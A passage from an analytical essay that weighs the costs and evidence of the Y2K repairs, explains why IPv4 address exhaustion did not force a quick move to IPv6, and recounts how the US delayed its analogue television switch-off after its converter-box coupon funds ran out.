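A count of zero is also weaker evidence than it looks. If failures happen independently and three are expected, the chance of seeing none is e⁻³, or about 5 percent. By the usual statistical standard, a year with no critical failures therefore cannot rule out an expected number of nearly 3 × 1.9, or about six, in the following year. Six critical failures would still be far from the collapse some people feared. One forecaster quoted in The Independent had expected 10 percent of companies to go out of business. Quiggin's argument works well against that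 sort of prediction and against checking everything, but it is a poor reason to leave a bank's main systems unrepaired.

1999 may also have been less quiet than it seemed. The President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion said that over 70 percent of surveyed companies had Y2K glitches before the New Year, and that the public knew about almost none of them. Reporting was no better afterwards. GAO notes that the government could not make private companies report incidents. Abroad, 32 countries, including Australia, Britain and Germany, reported no incidents on the official international website, although reliable news services had reported some. Senator Bob Bennett, who chaired the Senate committee, said that many people overseas were simply embarrassed, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*.

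So the official counts of failures are too low, probably by a lot, but this supports the case for the repairs less than their defenders think. A company that could keep a failure secret had usually fixed the system before customers noticed, which is how fix on failure is meant to work. Quiggin reads the Council's explanation as an admission that most small businesses had followed that policy successfully.

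### When it makes sense to wait

Whether to check a system in advance or wait depends on the cost of checking it (C), the chance that it has a fault that will make it fail (p), and the damage if it does fail, including the emergency repair (D). If a check reliably finds the fault, checking in advance is worthwhile when pD is greater than C.

Kraft, the food company, found three or four faulty controllers among the 832 it tested, which puts p at around 0.4 percent, or one fault for every 208 to 277 controllers. Testing was therefore worthwhile if a failure would have cost more than roughly 200 to 280 times as much as a test. A controller that undercooks food could easily do that much damage, but an office fax machine that prints the wrong year could not. Kraft's result is better evidence than most because the company counted the sound controllers as well as the faulty ones.

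For embedded chips in general, people badly overestimated p. In late 1998 and early 1999, projections put the failure rate at 2 to 3 percent. By the last quarter of 1999, the Senate committee says, test results pointed to 0.001 percent. At that rate, checking a chip is worthwhile only if its failure would cost at least 100,000 times as much as the check, but the better estimate came too late to save much money. Kraft's rate was about 400 times higher, perhaps because it was for programmed controllers rather than chips, and nobody had agreed on what to count.

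Other tests found faults that were plainly worth repairing. Thomas reports that when a Swedish nuclear utility set its clocks forward in 1998, the computers did not recognise the date and shut down the reactor. Britain's Ministry of Defence found that its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would not have fired. According to Thomas's own consultants, BP told them that one error on its oil platforms had justified the whole programme. These anecdotes show that serious faults existed but not how common they were, because people rarely tell stories about systems that passed.

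At least one earlier leap year did cause trouble, though Quiggin had also asked why none had caused any worth reporting if date errors were so dangerous. On 31 December 1996, the control system at an aluminium plant subtracted 366, the number of days already counted, from 366. It got zero where the program allowed only positive numbers, and the plant shut down, with damage to its equipment. Staff at a sister plant in Tasmania heard about this in time to override the same software by hand. Fix on failure worked for the second plant because the first had already failed. Such warnings would have been harder to pass on if many different systems had been failing on the same night.

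### Failures that did harm

The worst documented failure was in antenatal screening for Down's syndrome. The test estimates risk partly from the mother's age, which a computer at the Northern General Hospital in Sheffield began calculating wrongly for some women on 4 January 2000. Staff told 154 high-risk women that they were at low risk, according to The Independent's *Down's test anguish for 154 women after error*. Four of them gave birth to babies with Down's syndrome, and two others decided late in pregnancy to have abortions.

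The error continued until 24 May. According to the Independent's *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening*, the official inquiry found that staff had noticed the results looked odd but assumed that a different mix of women was coming for tests. The inquiry blamed overconfidence in a service that had worked well until then. The newspaper reports that a routine audit found the fault, but Thomas credits a health visitor who noticed an unusual number of babies with Down's syndrome.

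This case shows a weakness in fix on failure, which works only if somebody notices the failure. People quickly notice a computer that stops, but they may keep trusting one that produces plausible wrong numbers. Quiggin would exempt mission-critical systems from the policy, but an organisation has to examine its systems to find out which ones are mission-critical.

GAO gives counts for two other failures, which investigators traced mainly to people who had not upgraded. More than 7,000 small merchants were using an old version of a card-payment program, though the supplier said it had warned them in February 1999. The program made over 470,000 duplicate charges to customers, or about 67 per merchant. More than 5,800 of the merchants had corrected their systems by 19 January. In the other case, a contractor for Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, received about 11,000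 claims in two weeks that were dated 1900 or 2099.

These are the closest thing to a record of what unrepaired systems did. Many failed, and their owners fixed most of them within weeks. But customers and card companies had to deal with the duplicate charges, so merchants who considered only the cost to their own business would have had too little reason to upgrade in time.

Some failures came from the repairs themselves. The US Defense Department lost the use of a satellite intelligence system at the New Year and did not have it fully working again until 3 January. Thomas attributes this to a faulty Y2K fix. He also describes an Australian utility that could no longer issue accurate bills after a badly managed replacement project. It ran out of money, and the state government had to rescue it. Thomas was an expert witness in the court case that followed. A full account of the cost of the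 repairs would have to include such losses.

Most of the longer lists of failures are anecdotal. Thomas's list includes 15 nuclear reactor shutdowns in four countries, taken from a news item that is no longer online. The only nuclear incidents on the Senate committee's list are minor glitches in non-safety systems at seven plants, and the committee says it could not verify each incident or attribute it to Y2K.

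### The total cost

People usually put the worldwide cost at $300 billion to $500 billion. Thomas repeats this range but says it is "not well evidenced". The Senate committee traced the $500 billion figure to a journalist at Newsweek.

| Estimate | What it covers | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | United States | US Commerce Department |
| $134 billion | United States | IDC |
| $150–225 billion | United States | Gartner |
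| $200 billion | Private organisations worldwide | International Y2K Cooperation Center |
| $320 billion | World | IDC |
| $500 billion | World | Newsweek journalist |
| Nearly £400 billion (over $600 billion) | World | Guenier |

Gartner's highest estimate of the cost for the United States exceeds the International Y2K Cooperation Center's estimate for all private organisations worldwide. There was no agreed method for estimating the cost. Many organisations assumed a dollar per line of code, although the real price was falling. Some of the spending went on computers and software that companies would have bought a few years later anyway, so only the cost of buying them early should be counted as a Y2K cost. Quiggin suspects that Australia's official total of A$12 billion is also too high, because the federal government, which was more thorough than most, spent only A$544 million.

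The benefits are no easier to add up than the costs. Besides preventing failures, the work gave many organisations their first complete list of their own systems, and nobody has put a price on that. Any ratio of benefit to cost would be a guess, because the cost is uncertain by a factor of about two and nobody has measured the damage avoided.

### The preparedness paradox

The preparedness paradox is that successful prevention makes a danger look exaggerated, because no disaster follows. In a survey of 1,750 computer professionals and consumers in 2000, 63 percent thought Y2K had been mostly hype. An article in The Conversation argues that this was the wrong lesson, because software that others had corrected protected those who did nothing. It adds that climate change deniers and anti-vaccination activists now cite Y2K as a reason to distrust experts.

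The paradox is a good answer to people who call the danger a hoax because nothing happened. The New Year would have been quiet either if the danger was large and the repairs were good, or if the danger was small all along. An observer who sees only a prepared organisation and a quiet day learns almost nothing about which is true.

The same reasoning counts against officials who concluded from the lack of failures that the repairs had worked. A useless programme would have ended just as quietly as an essential one, and its managers could have claimed the same success. The paradox therefore makes waste as hard to criticise as good work, which is partly why Quiggin's cautious managers had so little to fear from overspending. Defenders also cannot rely indefinitely on the idea that other people's repairs protected the unprepared. It is true in many cases, but it could explain any outcome unless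 its supporters say who should have been left unprotected, such as the card merchants, who never installed the corrected version.

Guenier compares the repairs to fire insurance, which nobody regrets buying when their house doesn't burn down. The comparison is fair as a warning against hindsight, but people can still pay too much for insurance, and they can't tell whether they did without some idea of how likely a fire was. Guenier concedes that companies may have overspent.

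Quiggin suggests appointing an official sceptic, like the devil's advocate who used to argue against candidates for sainthood in the Catholic Church, and evaluating such programmes properly afterwards. The Australian government's final account of its programme ran to 17 pages and did not compare costs with benefits. Quiggin doubts that a sceptic and a proper evaluation would have prevented the overspending, though they might have reduced it.

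### The comparison that nobody made

The two sides have moved closer than their conclusions suggest. In *Y2K: Apocalypse averted or pointless panic?*, written 25 years after the event, Quiggin accepts that the repairs were right for large organisations whose critical systems relied on correct dates, but he objects to the work done elsewhere. He was on the board of a government body that had no such systems, where the recommended checks included the microwave ovens. Thomas accepts that suppliers, consultants and others exaggerated the threat. They still disagree about how much of the money went on systems that mattered, and no one recorded the spending in a way that would settle the question.

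Comparing countries cannot settle this, because countries differed in how much they used computers and when they started, and they used each other's corrected products. Investigators could have run a better test by comparing companies that repaired early with companies that waited, matching them by size, industry, country and software. They could have counted each group's failures during 2000 and measured how long the failures lasted and what they cost, including the cost to customers. The card-payment program nearly allowed such a comparison, because thousands of merchants had skipped the upgrade, but there were no matching figures for the merchants who had installed it.

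Organisations could also have kept unrepaired copies of their programs, run them on separate machines with the clocks set to 2000, and timed how long it took to fix the faults. This would have shown what fix on failure would have cost them without the benefit of other people's repairs. Many already had the machines and test data, because they were testing their repaired systems in the same way. A research budget of $100 million would have been 0.1% of the lowest estimate of American spending.

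## Why running out of IPv4 addresses did not force a change

People still argue about how dangerous Y2K was, but IPv4 addresses clearly did run out. On 3 February 2011 the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), which manages the worldwide stock, gave its last five large blocks to the regional registries that distribute addresses, according to *The IANA IPv4 Address Free Pool is now Depleted* (2011) from ARIN, the North American registry. Engineers had expected this for about twenty years and had published a replacement, IPv6, in 1995. But the internet kept growing on IPv4, and in early 2026 roughly half of its users still had no IPv6 connection.

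### Four billion addresses

Data crosses the internet in packets, and each packet carries the addresses of its sender and recipient. An IPv4 address has 32 binary digits, which allows 2³² (about 4.3 billion) addresses. Based on the counts in the *IPv4 Address Report* (2026), standards reserve about 14 percent of them for special purposes, leaving about 3.7 billion for public use.

That looked like plenty in the late 1970s. The ISP Column (2003), written monthly by Geoff Huston, notes that the total was ten to twenty times the number of telephone handsets in the world. Huston has tracked the supply of addresses for more than two decades and is now chief scientist at APNIC, the Asia-Pacific address registry.

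IPv6 addresses have 128 binary digits, which gives about 3.4 × 10³⁸ of them. An IPv4 packet has no room for an address that long, so a device that has only IPv4 cannot send anything to an IPv6 address or reply to one. Both ends must use the same protocol, or a machine between them must translate. Engineers looked for a design that would let old devices connect directly to new ones, but none proved viable, according to APNIC's *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026).

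### The plan of the 1990s

In 1990 the internet was still small, but it was doubling every year. Organisations received addresses in blocks of about 16.8 million, 65,536 or 256. Many found 256 too few and took 65,536, far more than most of them needed. Huston's *The IPv6 transition* (APNIC, 2024) reproduces a forecast from August 1990 that the blocks of 65,536 would run out in 1994.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, began with quick measures. It allowed address blocks of any size, and new regional registries made applicants show how many addresses they needed. Together with early address sharing, these measures postponed the expected shortage from two years away to at least a decade away. The IETF meant to use that time to introduce a new protocol, IPv6. It settled on the basic design in 1994 and published the specification in December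 1995.

Because IPv6 was incompatible with IPv4, the plan was for networks, computers and programs to add IPv6 while keeping IPv4, an arrangement called dual stack. Once everyone had both, they could switch IPv4 off. This was supposed to happen before the IPv4 addresses ran out. In December 1998 only about 30 percent were in use, so there seemed to be enough time.

Huston recalls that engineers thought a lot about the design of IPv6 and very little about how the world would adopt it. IPv4 had spread by itself, and they expected IPv6 to do the same. But IPv4 had given people access to the internet, while IPv6 was no faster or more secure than what they already had. There was also no authority that could order every network to switch by a set date.

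### The forecasts and the actual dates

One of the earliest forecasts was also one of the most accurate. In *IPv4 Address Lifetime*, Wilson recalls that an IETF group in the early 1990s expected addresses to run out around 2008 to 2011. Later predictions varied. The BBC reported that addresses would be gone by 2005, and APNIC's *Myth of Address shortage* collected rebuttals. In July 2003 Huston projected that the central pool would last until 2019 and saw "no visible evidence" that addresses would run out within a decade.

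Demand then grew faster. In September 2005, when the central pool held 64 blocks of 16.8 million addresses each, The Internet Protocol Journal (2005) printed two competing forecasts of how long the pool would last. Tony Hain, of the network equipment company Cisco, counted the blocks the pool had given to registries, which came to 22 in 18 months. At that rate the pool would last about 4.4 years, but demand was still accelerating, so Hain predicted four years, plus or minus one. Huston counted the addresses that had come into use on the public internet, about 7.5 blocks a year, and got 8.5 years.

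| Forecast made | By | Central pool empty | Regional pools empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2003 | Huston | 2019 | 2022 |
| September 2005 | Hain | mid-2009, give or take a year | 12 to 18 months later |
| September 2005 | Huston | 2014 | 2016 |
| November 2005 | Huston | May 2012 | May 2013 |
| July 2007 | Huston | – | mid-2010 (late 2009 to late 2011) |
| What happened | | February 2011 | April 2011 to September 2015 |

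Hain's central estimate was about a year and a half too early, and Huston's was about three years too late. Two months later, Huston's *Numerology* (2005) used a fuller model and missed by only 15 months. Hain and Huston agreed on what to do. Hain warned that moving to IPv6 would take many organisations several years, and Huston hoped the industry was listening. But a provider that needed three years to move would have had to start by about 2007 on Hain's forecast and 2013 on Huston's.

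By July 2007 Huston had found a curve that fitted the data better. The ISP Column's *The End of the (IPv4) World is Nigher!* (2007) warned that registries would start refusing requests for addresses, most likely in mid-2010. The routing tables that networks use to find one another then held about 230,000 entries for IPv4 and 875 for IPv6. The forecast turned out to be wrong by less than a year, and it gave providers in Asia almost four years' warning. In 2012 IPv6 still reached only about 0.5 percent of users. Optimistic forecasts may have added to the delay before 2005, but they cannot explain why so little happened after 2007.

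The addresses also ran out gradually. The Asia-Pacific registry reached the end of its general supply in April 2011, on the 15th according to JPNIC's *IPv4 address pool ran out in the Asia Pacific region* (2017) and on the 19th according to the *IPv4 Address Report*. Europe followed in September 2012, Latin America in June 2014 and North America in September 2015. But the Asia-Pacific registry had kept a reserve, from which each applicant could get up to 1,024 addresses, and APNIC (2015) reported that 10.3 million were still available more than four years later. The European registry made its last allocation of this kind on 25 November 2019 (Pediaditis, *The RIPE NCC has run out of IPv4 Addresses*, 2019). A new provider could therefore still get a few addresses for years after the official date, and could share them among many customers.

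### How sharing an address works

Network address translation (NAT) relies on port numbers, which computers attach to packets to tell their connections apart. Suppose a phone and a laptop in the same house open the same website. Each has a private address that works only inside the house. The home router replaces this address in every outgoing packet with its own public address. It also gives each connection a different port number, say 40001 for the phone and 40002 for the laptop, and records which device has which number. When the website replies to port 40002, the router looks up the number and passes the reply to the laptop.

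Mobile and broadband companies do the same for large numbers of customers, using equipment called carrier-grade NAT. A port number has 16 binary digits, so each public address has 65,536 (2¹⁶) ports. If a company gives each subscriber 1,000 ports, one address can serve 65 subscribers. A new provider in Asia with the maximum of 1,024 addresses could then connect more than 66,000 subscribers. Companies can serve even more by assigning ports only while a customer is using them.

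A single machine with one address can also host many websites, because browsers now send the site's name when they open an encrypted connection. Huston (2026) estimates in *IP Addresses through 2025* that more than 30 billion devices now use about 3 billion public addresses.

NAT took away the urgency mainly because a company could install it without waiting for anyone else. It worked immediately and with every existing website, whereas IPv6 was useful only if the other end of the connection had it too. The IETF disliked NAT and resisted writing standards for it, partly because it feared that standards would legitimize NAT. Companies used it anyway, in versions that behaved differently from one another.

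The longer people relied on NAT, the less they missed having a public address for every device. NAT works well when a customer's device contacts a server, but it gets in the way when one customer's device tries to contact another's. Programs that did not work behind NAT fell out of use, and developers designed new ones that did. IPv6 would have given every device its own public address again, but by then most popular services did not need one. Huston says NAT cannot absorb growth forever, but nobody knows when it will reach its limit, whereas the date windows used in Y2K repairs would fail on a known date.

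### The trade in addresses

Organisations that had received large blocks in the early days often had addresses to spare, and after the pools ran low the registries allowed them to sell. Huston had suggested in 2007 that a price might give the industry a clearer signal to move than any public warning. One broker, IPv4.Global, publishes its sales:

| Period | Price per address |
|---|---|
| Before 2016 | just under $10 |
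| 2019 to mid-2020 | $20–25 |
| End of 2021 | $45–60 |
| End of 2023 | $26–40 |
| December 2025 to early January 2026 | $22 on average, $9 at the lowest |

The price of IPv4 addresses rose for a while and then fell. Huston thinks Amazon, the largest buyer, took the early rise for a long-term trend and stocked up for its cloud computing customers. Once the biggest buyers had what they needed, the others did not buy enough to keep the price up. Buyers and sellers had transferred at most 342 million addresses by the start of 2026, about 9 percent of the total.

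Because providers could share addresses among subscribers, high address prices alone were never likely to make them adopt IPv6. A provider with 10,000 new subscribers would pay $220,000 to buy each of them an address at $22. With 65 subscribers sharing each address, it would need only 154 addresses, which would cost about $3,400, or about $9,200 if the price rose to $60. The full saving is smaller because the provider also has to buy and run the NAT equipment.

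The price matters more to people who run servers, because a server that accepts connections from anyone on the internet usually needs a public address. Amazon has charged its cloud customers $0.005 an hour for each IPv4 address since 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *IPv6 usage reaches historic 50 percent across Google services matching IPv4*. That is about $44 a year, or twice the recent price of buying an address outright. The charge probably persuaded some engineers to add IPv6, according to the same article.

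### Why it did not pay to move first

A provider that adds IPv6 has to configure, monitor and support a second network while still running the first. Its customers see the same websites and will not pay more for them. The ISP Column concluded in 2007 that companies were not necessarily short-sighted, because there was no business case for adopting IPv6.

Suppose sharing IPv4 addresses costs a provider *a* dollars per subscriber each year, and adding IPv6 costs another *c* dollars. A fraction *f* of the provider's traffic goes to services that have IPv6. If the cost of sharing falls in proportion to IPv4 traffic, adding IPv6 saves *fa* dollars, so it is worthwhile when *fa* is greater than *c*. For illustration, if *a* is $2 and *c* is $1, a provider that adds IPv6 when *f* is 10 percent spends a dollar to save 20 cents. It breaks even only when *f* reaches 50 percent. The provider can't control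 *f*, which depends on what everyone else does. Cheaper address sharing through NAT lowers *a*, which raises the break-even level of *f*.

For years *f* was close to zero. Software developers saw no point in supporting IPv6 if computers did not have it, computer makers saw none if providers did not carry it, and providers saw none if there was nothing to reach with it. Operating system makers were the first to add IPv6, but computers that had it on networks that did not used automatic methods to send IPv6 packets through IPv4 connections. One of these methods failed 20 to 30 percent of the time and another about 40 percent, and users and engineers blamed IPv6 itself.

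Networks that adopted IPv6 also made it easier for others to stay on IPv4. Most devices that support both protocols prefer IPv6, so a network that adds it needs fewer IPv4 addresses. Huston points out that this lowers the market price of IPv4 addresses. A company that never adopts IPv6 can then buy the addresses it needs for less, partly because its competitors paid for the transition.

IPv6 spread once it cost less to deploy. Running IPv4 and IPv6 together was too expensive on third-generation mobile networks. Fourth-generation networks removed the extra cost, and companies were building them anyway. New companies also had less reason to prefer IPv4, because they had few addresses and no old network to protect. The Indian mobile operator Reliance Jio built its network around IPv6, and its main competitors followed. Between 2012 and the start of 2018, the share of users with IPv6 rose from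 0.5 to 17.4 percent.

### How far IPv6 has spread

On 28 March 2026, the share of Google's users who reached it over IPv6 passed half for the first time, at 50.10 percent (Ford, 2026, *18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority*). APNIC's measurement, which uses tests embedded in online advertisements, stood at 42 percent in April. APNIC says the gap is probably because it weights each country by its number of internet users.

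Both figures count users, and counting traffic can give a very different result. The network engineer Bush (2026) objected in *More than half of google traffic is now ipv6* that Google's number mostly reflects "us humans looking at youtube". IPv6 made up about 10 percent of traffic at the Seattle exchange, where networks pass traffic to one another. But much IPv6 traffic never crosses an exchange. Jordi Palet, commenting on APNIC's article, noted that big content companies have adopted IPv6 and keep copies of their videos close to viewers, so a video may cross an exchange only once even if thousands of people watch it.

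Websites are split about as evenly as users. A crawl of 5.3 million website hosts in August 2026 found that 54 percent supported both IPv4 and IPv6 and 46 percent supported only IPv4, according to CircleID's *IPv6 Growth Remains Concentrated Among Major Infrastructure Providers*. Much of the growth in IPv6 support came from large hosting companies that can supply it without the website's owner having to decide anything.

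Countries differ much more. In the table below, the figures for Brazil and China come from APNIC's measurements and the others from Ford. Telecompaper's *Brazil achieves milestone as 60% of internet users adopt IPv6* reported the Brazilian figure in October 2026. The Chinese figure is for the end of 2025.

| Country | IPv4 addresses per person | Users with IPv6 |
|---|---|---|
| France | 1.26 | 73% |
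| India | 0.03 | 72% |
| Brazil | 0.36 | 60% |
| China | 0.24 | 54% |
| Italy | 0.93 | 17% |
| Spain | 0.68 | 10% |

India, with about one IPv4 address for every 33 people, fits the idea that scarcity leads to adoption, but the European countries do not. France has more addresses per person than Spain or Italy, yet it also has far more IPv6 adoption. Egypt's adoption is even lower than Spain's or Italy's, at 4 percent. In many countries a few large providers serve most users, so one company's decision can greatly change the national adoption rate, as Reliance Jio's did in India.

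The United States government tried to create demand for IPv6 by requiring its own agencies to adopt it. In 2005 the White House budget office, OMB, told federal agencies to have their main networks ready for IPv6 by June 2008. An agency could comply by showing that its network could carry IPv6 traffic, and it did not have to use IPv6 afterwards. OMB set further targets in 2010, and in 2020 it told agencies to have 20 percent of their networked equipment running on IPv6 alone by the end of fiscal year 2023 and 80 percent by the end of fiscal year 2025. Running on IPv6 alone is much harder than running IPv4 and IPv6 together, so these percentages are not comparable with those for users. But in 2020, 12 years after the first deadline, agencies evidently still had most of the work to do.

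The orders do not seem to have raised IPv6 adoption much in the rest of the country. APNIC's data show that American adoption was flat from mid-2019 to October 2024. American organisations hold about 44 percent of all allocated IPv4 addresses, or 4.67 per person, so many of them could manage without IPv6 for a long time.

### Whether the transition will finish

In 2024 Huston fitted a straight line to APNIC's IPv6 figures since January 2020 and found that it would reach 100 percent in late 2045. Google's data lead to a similar date. *IPv6 Deployment Passes Another Milestone* (Ford, 2022) reported that Google's figure first passed 40 percent on 30 April 2022. The next ten points took almost four years, and at that pace the remaining fifty would take until about October 2045. A straight line is only a rough guide, because adoption could slow if the last users are the hardest to move, or speed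 up once few people want IPv4.

Huston would consider the transition complete once a provider could run a normal service without IPv4, even if not everyone had IPv6. Every service the provider's customers use would first have to offer IPv6, and in 2024 only 47 percent of the top 1,000 websites did. Until they all do, a provider can reduce its use of IPv4 but cannot switch it off and get the full saving.

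Huston even doubts that the original goal of a unique address for every device still makes sense. Large companies now keep copies of popular content near the people who use it, and users find services by name, so a service can change its address or share one with thousands of others without anybody noticing. Huston questions the need to restore unique addresses when the internet has worked without them for thirty years. By January 2026 Huston expected a fragmented network, but admitted that this view was "perhaps overly jaded".

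APNIC's 2026 article rejects the idea that the slow progress shows a failure. It argues that established companies had spent heavily on IPv4 and sensibly tried to get their money's worth, while newer ones adopted IPv6 where it was cheaper, and that different speeds are normal when no one is in charge. It adds that people who say IPv4 works fine overlook how complicated it has become, because NAT is no simpler to manage than the methods for moving to IPv6. *IPv6 reaches a turning point*, from the Latin American registry LACNIC, treats the 50 percent mark as a warning to businesses that offering only IPv4 will give their customers slower and less reliable service.

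The defenders are right that IPv6 works at a very large scale. India could hardly have connected so many people with so few IPv4 addresses without using IPv6 or sharing addresses even more heavily. But the plan to replace IPv4 before the addresses ran out failed, since almost nobody had IPv6 in 2011. The 50 percent figure is also a poor guide to when IPv4 can be retired, because most people who have IPv6 still use IPv4 for the services that lack it. Huston's case is stronger on whether the transition will finish, since neither the price of addresses nor the present rate of adoption suggests that companies are in a hurry.

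### What the workaround costs

Some of the cost appears in providers' accounts, because they have to buy carrier-grade NAT equipment, expand it as traffic grows, and run two protocols for as long as the transition lasts. *What is IPv4 Run Out?*, from the European registry RIPE NCC, says that buying or sharing addresses may make sense in the short term but does not present either as a solution. Newcomers pay more than established companies, which received their addresses for no more than registry fees.

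Much of the remaining burden falls on people who never chose NAT. If a website receives a flood of requests from one address, they could come from an attacker or from hundreds of ordinary customers who share it. Readers of Huston's 2024 article described websites blocking users or making them solve puzzles to prove they were human. Sharing also makes it harder for the police to identify who used an address, since they may also need the port number and the exact time. Developers have to write and test extra code to detect which kind of NAT their program is behind, and the lack of a standard makes this harder.

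The harm to competition is harder to measure and may be the largest. NAT makes it hard for a small developer to offer a service in which customers' devices connect directly to one another, so the data usually passes through a company's servers. Huston thinks this has helped a small number of very large companies entrench themselves. NAT is only one reason for their size, though, and it also helps keep unwanted traffic away from home devices.

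Huston pointed out in 2007 that NAT would remain attractive to providers as long as they did not bear its costs directly. A provider deciding whether to add IPv6 compares its own expenses, which don't include the customers blocked because of NAT, the extra code developers write to work around it, or the services nobody builds because of it.

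## How countries switched off analogue television

Governments could switch off analogue television because broadcasters need a licence to transmit, whereas nobody had the authority to switch off IPv4. British ministries concluded that the move to digital would probably never finish if left to the market, according to the National Audit Office's *Preparations for Digital Switchover* (2008). Governments therefore set switch-off dates. Britain kept to its timetable, while the United States missed its first target and postponed its second six days before it was due.

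### Why both signals could not continue

An analogue television cannot decode a digital signal, so broadcasters had to transmit their programmes in both forms until people had new equipment. American stations needed a second channel to do this. Kruger (2006), in *Digital Television*, reports that about 1,600 stations each received an extra 6-megahertz channel in 1997. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, estimated that this spectrum was worth $11 billion to $70 billion, but Congress did not authorise an auction. Stations eventually had to give back one of their two channels.

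Several digital channels fit in the space of one analogue channel, so after the switchover all full-power American stations could fit into channels 2 to 51. Mobile phone companies and the emergency services could use channels 52 to 69, a block of 108 megahertz, but only once the television stations had left.

In Britain, analogue signals also limited the coverage of digital television. Digital transmitters ran at low power beside the analogue ones, and engineers had to replace the transmitters in an order that avoided interference. Digital television through an aerial reached 73 percent of British households before the switchover and was due to reach 98.5 percent after it.

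The US government auctioned airwaves for $19 billion, according to NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that later helped households prepare. The British government expected the switchover to cost £4.6 billion and bring benefits worth £6.3 billion. Consumers would pay £3.8 billion of the costs and receive £5.1 billion of the benefits, mostly from having more channels. Economists had valued the extra channels by asking people what they would pay for them, which is an uncertain method.

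The switchover freed spectrum for others to use, but its costs fell mainly on households that watched old sets through an aerial, since cable and satellite companies could convert the signal for their customers. American broadcasters estimated that 19.6 million households, or 17 percent, relied entirely on such sets. Each set needed a converter box costing $40 to $70. In a 2008 survey, 19 percent of households with incomes below $50,000 risked losing all television, compared with 7 percent of those above $100,000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Transition to Digital Television*.

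### A deadline with exceptions

The FCC first aimed to end analogue broadcasting in 2006, and in 1997 Congress wrote 31 December 2006 into law. But the law required the FCC to give stations in a local market more time if any one of three conditions applied:

- a station affiliated with one of the four national networks was not yet broadcasting in digital;
- converter boxes were not generally available;
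- at least 15 percent of households had neither a digital set or converter nor a subscription to a digital service such as cable or satellite.

The last condition made the deadline depend on households preparing for the switch, which the deadline was supposed to make them do. If enough of them waited, analogue television would continue and they would lose nothing. Kruger writes that few observers, if any, believed that 85 percent of homes would be ready by 2006. The condition about converter boxes would probably have delayed the switch anyway, because no cheap box was on the market even in 2007.

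Congress removed the exceptions in the Deficit Reduction Act of 2005, which President Bush signed in February 2006. The act required all full-power stations to end analogue broadcasts on 17 February 2009, whether or not households were ready, and provided up to $1.5 billion to subsidise converter boxes.

That gave the country three years, but NTIA needed two of them to set up the subsidy, because it had to write rules, hire a contractor and persuade manufacturers to design a cheap box. NTIA's *Outside the Box* (2010) dates the final rules to March 2007 and the first approved box to that September. NTIA mailed the first coupons on 17 February 2008, a year before the switch-off.

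### The trial in Wilmington

The FCC tested the change in Wilmington, North Carolina, where most stations ended their analogue broadcasts at noon on 8 September 2008. About 180,000 households in the area had television, and about 14,000 of them relied on an aerial. Over the next five days the FCC's helpline received 1,828 calls. Only 5 percent of the callers had not known about the change, while 18 percent had trouble with their converter boxes and 23 percent with aerials or reception.

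A further 30 percent were outside the Wilmington area and could no longer receive its NBC station, because the digital signal did not reach as far as the analogue one. Other viewers were affected by what engineers call the digital cliff, which means that a weak digital signal may give no picture where a weak analogue signal would give a fuzzy but watchable one.

The Wilmington trial showed officials that advertising the date was not enough, because people also had to connect a box, scan for channels and sometimes move or replace an aerial. NTIA and the FCC changed their campaigns to encourage people to try their boxes early. But Wilmington was a small market where officials had made a special effort, and the trial could not show whether the national subsidy would run out.

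### How the coupons ran out

Any household could ask for two $40 coupons, each for use towards a separate converter box. The coupons expired after 90 days, and at first NTIA could not replace them. NTIA had considered limiting the scheme to homes that relied on an aerial, but it had no way to check which ones did. By March 2009 it had sent coupons to more than 29 million households. If the broadcasters' estimate of 19.6 million aerial-only homes was right, at least nine million recipients had another way to watch.

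Eight days after the Wilmington switch-off, GAO's *Digital Television Transition* (2008) warned that demand for converter-box coupons was likely to surge before the deadline. Only 9 percent of households had requested coupons by June, while up to 35 percent had at least one set that might stop working. NTIA had been slow to handle the initial rush, taking an average of more than 19 days to issue a coupon between February and June, though the average had fallen to 9 days by May and June. GAO found no specific plan for another surge and recommended that NTIA develop one.

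NTIA published a plan on 6 November, and GAO recorded its recommendation on processing requests quickly as implemented. The programme's next problem, however, was money. NTIA was urging people to apply early, with the slogan "Apply, Buy, and Try", and in November and December 6.6 million households requested 12.2 million coupons. On 24 December, Representative Ed Markey said NTIA now expected to delay or refuse coupons without more funding, according to eWeek's *Feds Tapped Out of DTV Coupons*.

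By law, NTIA could commit no more than $1.34 billion to coupons. Each coupon it posted tied up $40 until somebody used it or it expired. The programme reached the ceiling on 4 January 2009, and NTIA announced the next day that new applicants would have to wait. Figures for 15 January, in TV Technology's *NTIA statistics reveal status of DTV converter coupon program*, show what had happened to the money:

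| Coupons on 15 January 2009 | Number |
|---|---|
| Used | 19.8 million |
| Expired | 13.7 million |
| Posted and still valid | 11.0 million |
| On the waiting list | 2.1 million |

NTIA had committed $1.31 billion but had paid out only $757 million. Of the coupons that people had used or let expire, 41 percent had expired. If the same share of the valid coupons expired, NTIA would get back enough money for 4.5 million more coupons, over twice the number on the waiting list that day. Even if only 20 percent expired, it could send coupons to everyone on the list. But the law did not let NTIA spend this money before the coupons expired, and a coupon posted in early January could remain valid until April, well after the switch-off.

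Gomez told Congress that the waiting list kept growing until it peaked at 4.2 million coupons on 5 March (*Testimony of Acting Assistant Secretary Gomez on the Digital Television Transition*). In January, the ratings company Nielsen had estimated that 6.5 million households, or 5.7 percent, would be left without television if the switch happened then (Digital TV News, *6.5 Million U.S. Homes Still Unprepared for the Switch to Digital Television*, 2009).

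### The vote to postpone

On 8 January, President-elect Obama's transition team asked congressional leaders to consider a delay, citing the coupon shortage and too little help for the most vulnerable households. The outgoing commerce secretary, Carlos Gutierrez, opposed a delay and asked for $250 million so that NTIA could send out coupons immediately. Some legislators, mostly Republicans, wanted to keep the date and change the accounting rule, according to Next TV's *Treasury to Get Nine-Figure Return On Coupon Program*.

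The House first voted 258 to 168 for the delay, short of the two-thirds majority that vote required. A revised bill passed on 4 February, and Obama signed the DTV Delay Act on 11 February. It moved the deadline to 12 June and let households replace expired coupons. The economic stimulus law, which Obama signed on 17 February, the original deadline, provided $650 million for the switchover. This included at least $490 million for 12.25 million more coupons and up to $90 million for publicity and practical help.

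NTIA cleared the waiting list for coupons by 21 March. It also began sending them by first-class post, which it expected to cut delivery from 21 working days to nine. The FCC set up more telephone support and paid for help in people's homes. The switchover in Wilmington had shown that many people needed this help.

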